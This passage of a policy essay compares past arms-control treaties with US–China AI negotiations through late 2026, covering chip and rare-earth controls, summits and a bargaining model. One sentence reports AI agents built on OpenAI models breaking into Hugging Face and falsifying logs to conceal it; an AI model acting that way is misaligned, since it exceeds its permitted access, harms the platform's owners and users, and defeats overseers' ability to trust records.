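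The treaty also allowed much closer inspection than earlier ones. Inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed, made short-notice visits and lived next to one missile plant in each country. Banning the whole class of missiles made inspection easier, because any missile an inspector found was a violation. Coe and Vaynman's argument that a limit above zero needs less monitoring than a ban can still be true, because a violation of a high limit does less harm, even though it is harder to recognize.

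The right to inspect ended in 2001. According to the American government, Russia began secretly developing a prohibited missile by the mid-2000s. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014 and withdrew in August 2019. The dates suggest that the inspections had been useful, though they can't prove that Russia would have complied if inspections had continued. By then Russia had other reasons to want such missiles, including the growing arsenals of neighbors that the treaty did not bind.

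### Iran, 2013 to 2026

Iran was the rising side in its negotiations with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It said its nuclear program was peaceful, but the uranium enrichment that produces reactor fuel can also produce material for a bomb. In 2013, American officials estimated that Iran could make enough for one within two or three months if it decided to. Neither an attack nor more sanctions was certain to prevent this.

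The first agreement, in November 2013, was small and temporary. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5% and agreed to dilute or convert its more highly enriched stock. In return it got limited relief from sanctions, including $4.2 billion of its own frozen money in eight installments. Iran received some installments only after inspectors had confirmed particular steps, a staged exchange of the kind described earlier.

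The full agreement followed in July 2015. Iran reduced its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100. It also agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and shipped most of its stock to Russia. These limits and others were meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. A dispute over inspectors' access to a suspicious site that Iran had not declared could last up to 24 days. Even after that delay, the other parties would have had about 11 months to respond, if the inspectors knew where to look.

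A procedure called snapback was supposed to deter Iran from cheating. Normally, any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto new sanctions. Under the deal, a party that accused Iran of a serious violation could start a 30-day countdown, after which the old UN sanctions would return unless the council voted to keep them lifted. An accuser that was a permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to protect Iran, and restoring the sanctions did not require new support.

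Iran had shipped out uranium and filled the core of a reactor with concrete, but nothing comparable restrained the United States, whose president could restore its own sanctions by signing an order. President Trump did so in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Trump objected that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups, and that some of its main limits would expire. The expiry dates were also a commitment problem, since Iran might become harder to restrain once the limits ended.

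Iran kept to the limits for another year, hoping that European governments could preserve some of the economic benefits. It then broke them in stages. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the level needed for a weapon. American estimates of the time it needed to produce enough material for a bomb eventually fell from about a year to a week or two. Its engineers had also learned to use more advanced centrifuges, and returning to the old terms could not undo that knowledge.

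Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22. Inspectors estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer verify where the material was. The strikes may have delayed the program, but they made what remained harder to monitor. This matters for Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison between such attacks and the sabotage of AI projects, because a state that relies on repeated attacks needs to know which targets remain.

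The right to use snapback was due to expire on October 18, 2025. Britain, France and Germany started the countdown on August 28, after offering to extend the deadline if Iran restored inspections and resumed talks. The sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognize them. The procedure worked as its designers intended, but it did not keep Iran within the limits. American sanctions had already done most of the economic damage that was meant to deter Iran, so by 2025 the threat of snapback was much weaker.

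On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Neither the 2015 deal nor the attempts to replace it had settled whether Iran would be allowed to become stronger in the long run. The American withdrawal from the deal had removed limits that inspectors could check and given Iranian leaders a strong reason to doubt the next American promise. The withdrawal does not fully explain the war, however, because eight years passed between the two and Iran made its own decisions about enrichment and inspectors in that time.

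### What the cases have in common

The agreements lasted for very different lengths of time:

| Agreement | Time in operation | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty | 1923–1936 | Japan withdrew with two years' notice |
| SALT I limits on launchers | 1972–1977 | The term ended, but both sides largely observed the limits for several more years |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew to develop missile defenses |
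| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 in full | The United States withdrew, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later |

Four of the five ended because a party openly left, and in three cases that party was the United States. Secret cheating was a major reason only for the end of the INF Treaty. Verification strongly influenced what governments agreed to sign, but it could not make a later government want to stay. Penalties for leaving were weak, even in agreements that punished cheating heavily.

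The negotiators most readily gave up weapons whose value was uncertain or that they could not afford. The battleships of 1921 were unfinished, and the missile defenses of 1972 were unlikely to work well. Governments were much less willing to trade a lead they already had, as with MIRVs, or one they strongly hoped for, as with SDI. This fits the argument for settling before anyone knows who will win. Reykjavik is a partial exception, because uncertainty about SDI made agreement harder. Reagan and Gorbachev were unsure how far SDI would shift the balance of power, but they both knew which country would benefit.

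Rivals also moved their efforts to whatever a deal left out. After 1922 the navies built cruisers, and after 1972 the superpowers added warheads to their missiles. Such a deal can still be worthwhile if the new competition is cheaper or safer than the old one. The cruiser competition was cheaper, but the added warheads made the arsenals more vulnerable to a first strike.

Five chosen cases can't prove a rule. Even in a random sample of five, a pattern that fails 45% of the time would hold in every case about once in 20 tries. These five are far from random. All are famous, all involved the United States, and four concerned nuclear weapons. In all five, the two sides already wanted to talk, which leaves out the many rivals who never tried. The cases also allow several explanations. Japan may have accepted the 60% ratio because it feared losing the race, because it was short of money or because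 Kato was unusually farsighted, and the record supports all three.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Hughes could offer to sink American battleships because the US Navy owned them. Private companies own most frontier models and the data centers that run them, so a government would be promising restraint on the companies' behalf. Private firms also built the ships and missiles in the older cases, but they worked to government orders and had few other buyers.

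Software is also much easier to copy than a weapon. In 1922 a navy could show that it had cut up a battleship, but a company that deletes a model in front of inspectors may have another copy elsewhere. Inspectors in Iran could weigh uranium and compare the result with earlier records, but that method would not work for a file. The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent, since American scientists would have kept their knowledge after the last bomb was gone. AI makes the problem worse because a copied model can be used at once, while the scientists would have needed a factory to build another bomb.

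The pace of AI leaves less time to negotiate. The SALT I talks took 30 months, more than four times as long as the lead ChinaTalk estimates the United States has over China in AI. The Soviet Union needed four years to match the first American atomic test and five to match the first MIRV test. Those gaps gave a government time to notice its mistake, though not always to correct it. An AI agreement that took as long to negotiate as SALT I could be out of date by the time the parties signed it, unless it included a way to revise its limits.

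The hardest difference to overcome may be that AI has no agreed unit of measurement. Hughes proposed tonnage as the measure of naval strength, and the treaty defined precisely what to include in a ship's weight. In SALT I the parties counted launchers, which became a poor measure once each missile carried several warheads. The Iran deal had a better measure, because physicists could convert the number of centrifuges and the amount of uranium into an estimate of how many months Iran was from having material for a bomb. Nobody has a comparable formula for estimating from chips and algorithms how soon an AI system will become dangerous. Compute is the closest equivalent to tonnage, but a limit on it becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Hughes faced a similar problem with aircraft in 1921 and left them out of the proposal.

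## How the United States and China have bargained over AI

The bargaining began with compute, which is an imperfect measure of strength in AI but one that Washington could restrict. On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department began to require licenses for selling China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States would no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in chips and now wanted as large a lead as possible. In the bargaining model, Washington was trying to enlarge a future shift in power that China had reason to fear.

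### From chip controls to the Geneva talks

Nvidia designed slower chips for the Chinese market, and the Commerce Department restricted those too in October 2023. China responded to American chip controls with its own controls on raw materials. In August 2023 it began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, one day after a new round of American chip rules.

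Between those two steps, on May 14, 2024, the governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva, where the Chinese side turned to export controls. They issued no joint statement. Washington had restricted chips before it raised safety, which gave Beijing little reason to treat chip restrictions and safety as separate subjects.

Six months later, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) quotes Sullivan as calling this the first such statement by the two countries. China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months (Nover, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, 2024). Washington gave up very little, because a presidential memo had already forbidden the use of AI to get around launch procedures. The agreement was probably easier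 to reach because neither side had to accept inspections or give up any strength it would want in a later negotiation.

The dialogue lapsed after President Trump took office in January 2025. An outgoing official told the Los Angeles Times that they had urged the new team to continue it but found little interest.

### Rare earths and the truce of 2025

Rare earths are metals used in the magnets in cars, missiles and many other products, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began to require export licenses for seven of them. Carmakers soon ran short, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week. Also in April, Washington blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules, but it allowed them again in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of a deal to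 get magnets. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

In October China went much further, with new rules that would have covered foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with case-by-case review for uses in advanced chips and in AI with military potential. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. When the two presidents met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, each side suspended its newest measures for a year. The United States put off a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies.

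According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China had committed to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths. Beijing had announced only that it would suspend the October rules, so the licensing system from April stayed in place.

In December 2025 Trump also agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The H200's rated speed is more than six times that of the H20.

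### Three summits in 2026

Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, revived the AI talks. The Los Angeles Times says it alarmed both governments. At a summit in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to launch an official dialogue on AI, as a Chinese spokesman confirmed in The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. When reporters asked Trump which guardrails they had discussed, he replied, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026)).

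The summit also created a Board of Trade to negotiate over "non-sensitive" goods. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out that this excluded chips, AI and export controls. The separation protects soybean sales from disputes over chips, but it also makes it harder to exchange a concession on trade for one on AI. Fearon thought such exchanges were one way states could settle disputes that seem to allow no compromise.

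Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first round of the dialogue in the United States in September, according to UDN's Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Later that month, Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a lasting "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other.

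The weeks before their next meeting were less friendly. In a video call on November 6, He protested against new American restrictions, and the US trade representative asked for action on rare earths (Fakti.bg's *China voices concern to US over new trade measures*). Four days later, Bessent said the dialogue would probably include exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

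On November 16, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC but Face New AI Chip*, the rule requires licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent announced the presidents' understanding on human involvement in major military operations.

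UDN reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would be on November 27. Neither government appears to have announced a result by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The trade truce, which they have extended once, expires on January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

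### How the two accounts differ

Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) appears to reproduce the White House's list of results from the September summit, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) summarizes the Chinese list. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes both Bessent and the Chinese state news agency on Shenzhen.

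| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology, September | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence", with no mention of a change |
| Rare earths, September | The two sides are still working on American concerns about shortages | No mention |
| Military AI, November | AI must not be autonomous in major military actions | The two countries should keep AI under human control |
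| Chips, November | Bessent says proper restrictions will be in place | No mention |

The most important gap is on military AI. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. Beijing or a later American president could ignore it and deny having broken a promise.

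Both lists do say that the relationship should rest on fairness, but China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that fairness includes not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage" (quoted in *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, part of a Chinese state media supplement in the Los Angeles Times). Washington would hardly accept that definition, which is close to a demand that the United States give up the goal Sullivan announced in 2022. Bessent summarized American policy after Shenzhen as "We must stay ahead".

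### Who expects to gain by waiting

Both sides talk as if time favored them. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that after Shenzhen Trump said the United States was leading "by a lot" and that "whoever wins SI wins". Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators think Washington asked for talks because it fears losing ground, and that tighter controls will only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. If each government really believes that time favors it, neither has much reason to settle soon, because an early deal is valuable as insurance and a confident government doesn't think it needs insurance.

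Most of these statements would be easy to abandon. Trump said in September that new guardrails might endanger American leadership. At the APEC summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). A day later he announced "joint guardrails" with China and told a reporter that both presidents wanted moderate rules, but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Trump could cite one of these statements to support whatever Washington does next, so any audience cost would be small.

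Xi's call to keep AI under human control is just as flexible, since almost any policy short of handing power to machines would satisfy it. Both armed forces are trying to use AI to act faster. Five days after Xi left Washington, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military also wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. Both efforts could continue if a general's advance approval of a whole campaign counted as human control, and the Trump administration has not said whether it would.

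Xi has committed China a little more firmly to sharing AI with poorer countries. In July, he said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", and he later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. China may nonetheless be preparing to stop releasing its best models. If it did, governments that built their services on free Chinese models would notice and could turn to American suppliers. China would therefore lose something by breaking its promise, though probably less than it would gain by keeping a decisive model to itself.

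China's small orders for the H200 are better evidence of what it expects. It has accepted less computing power now to build up its own suppliers, whereas a government that thought it was falling further behind every month would want all the chips it could get. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying China's suppliers are "probably many years behind", so Beijing appears willing to wait.

H200 orders may instead have been low because Chinese companies could already rent better chips abroad. The November rule provides a rough test. If it makes renting much harder and H200 orders then rise, the low orders had little to do with patience. If orders still stay low, Beijing probably expects to need American chips less in future.

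### What chips and rare earths can buy

Supporters of chip sales argue that if Chinese customers depend on Nvidia, Washington can later threaten to cut off their supply. Opponents reply that the chips make China stronger in the meantime. Chips that Chinese customers rent in third countries give Washington more leverage than chips they have already bought, because they can lose access to rented chips overnight.

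Once the United States restricted these rentals, it could no longer gain much by threatening to do so, though it can still offer to restore access in return for something else. The exemption for American companies may preserve some leverage, since Washington can control their foreign data centers more easily than those of a Malaysian firm.

Trump has also suggested that China might buy Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones are available. This resembles the policy Sullivan abandoned, in which the United States tried to keep a fixed lead over China. Beijing would have less to fear from waiting under a fixed lead than under a growing one, so a fixed lead could support a more durable bargain. But Washington would have to keep selling stronger chips even when relations were bad, and the reversals over the H20 give Beijing little reason to expect that.

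Cutting off rare earths closes factories within weeks, so it raises what the United States loses immediately if talks fail, whereas withholding chips hurts China more slowly, by making it weaker in later rounds. The table below returns to the original example, with the United States as A, on the assumption that a rare-earth embargo would make the United States lose an extra 0.1 of the stake if talks fail, and that a chip embargo would raise the United States' chance of prevailing from 0.60 to 0.65.

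| Which embargo is possible | Least the United States will accept | Most China will let it have | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Chips only | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Rare earths only | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With these invented numbers, the two threats cancel out, which is roughly what happened in Busan. Using either threat also weakens it, because an embargo gives the other side a reason to build its own supply. The bargain moves toward the second row if American refineries are ready before Chinese chip factories, and toward the third if the chip factories are ready first. Each government may therefore prefer a short truce, like the present one, to a permanent settlement if it thinks its own supply will be ready first.

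Rare earths seem to give China a real but limited counter-threat. They helped China regain access to the H20 and win a delay of the rule on subsidiaries. But they have not secured Nvidia's best chips, which Washington has withheld through four years of disputes, and they did not stop the November rule. China seems better able to block a new restriction than to remove an old one, perhaps because Washington has already borne the political and commercial consequences of the old ones.

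China has also not given up the threat. In September, almost a year after Busan, the White House was still trying to get rare-earth shipments back to "appropriate levels". Beijing may have been keeping up the pressure on purpose, or its licensing offices may have been slow. Washington can't easily tell which, and that uncertainty is useful to Beijing.

### Does Beijing want to slow the leader?

A suspicious American can explain China's position without assuming that China cares about safety. The country that is behind gains most from a slowdown, as long as it can keep catching up. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should use their respective strengths rather than guard against each other (Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026)). Taken literally, this would mean an end to export controls. In October, Wang called for "globally applicable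 rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)), and such rules would constrain the leading country first.

China doesn't seem to be mainly trying to slow the United States, though, since one would then expect it to propose a way of doing so. Xi's published remarks in September and November name no limit on training or compute, and they stress access to the technology at least as much as control over it. A strict limit would also bind Chinese companies, and would lock in the American lead if it came before they caught up. China seems to want to keep growing without interference more than it wants everybody to stop. Its position may also be sincere, because a government that worries a great deal about political control has its own reasons to fear AI that nobody controls.

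Many Chinese commentators make the same argument in reverse, attributing American interest in talks to weakness. When both sides reason like this, each becomes reluctant to propose safety measures, because the other will take a proposal as an admission of weakness. This may be one reason the talks have stuck to incidents and testing, where neither side has to ask the other to slow down.

A modest channel may still be a sensible place to start. Speaking about farm trade, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that early results on something relatively easy can build trust. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations allow, but that talking could still help both governments understand the risks (VOA).

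Some former American officials argue that the talks would serve US security by giving Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Beijing can read that argument too, and as with inspections, the insight one side hopes to gain gives the other a reason to reveal less.

The channel will also have to handle disputes over blame. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, but an AI agent inside a hospital's network may look the same in either case. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, but VOA describes hundreds of agents built with OpenAI models breaking into Hugging Face, an AI platform, and falsifying logs to hide it. An American government that believed Bessent would probably dismiss a Chinese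 report of an accident as an excuse. The first few reports may therefore matter more for their effect on trust between the two sides than for the harm they prevent.

In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such talks would go further than a hotline and fit the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects. Each government could apply such rules to its own companies without letting in foreign inspectors, but its rival would have to trust the results.

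### How far ahead the United States is

People who disagree about the American lead are often measuring different things. ChinaTalk's estimate of six to seven months is for finished models, while Bessent's "many years" is for the chips China makes for itself. Both can be true, because Chinese developers learn from American models and can still get some American chips. But the two figures support different forecasts. Someone who looks at chips will expect the gap between models to widen as training needs more computing power, while someone who looks at models will see that China has kept up despite four years of controls. Washington and Beijing could therefore agree on today's gap and still disagree about next year's, which matters more for deciding when to settle.

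The gap depends partly on American policy. Because Chinese developers would slow down if the United States held back its models, China has an interest in a deal that keeps those models available. Access to models could then become a concession worth bargaining for, much as access to chips is now.

A government's belief in its own lead can make it either more or less willing to accept limits. If the United States thinks it is far ahead and can win outright, it will demand a great deal in return for slowing down. But a large lead also makes a slowdown safer for the United States. Suppose the two countries agreed not to build anything better than today's best American model, and China then closed the gap at half its usual speed. China would need two years to catch up if it started 12 months behind, but only one year if it started six months behind.

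If Washington believes the gap is 12 months and Beijing believes it is six, a limit lasting 18 months could suit both. Washington would expect to be three months ahead when the limit ended, and Beijing would expect to have been level for half a year by then. This disagreement would make a deal easier to sign, unlike disagreement about who would win an unlimited race, which makes one harder. It would also make the deal more fragile, because one government would discover before the limit ended that it had been wrong. If ChinaTalk's estimate is right, that would be the American government, after about 13 months.
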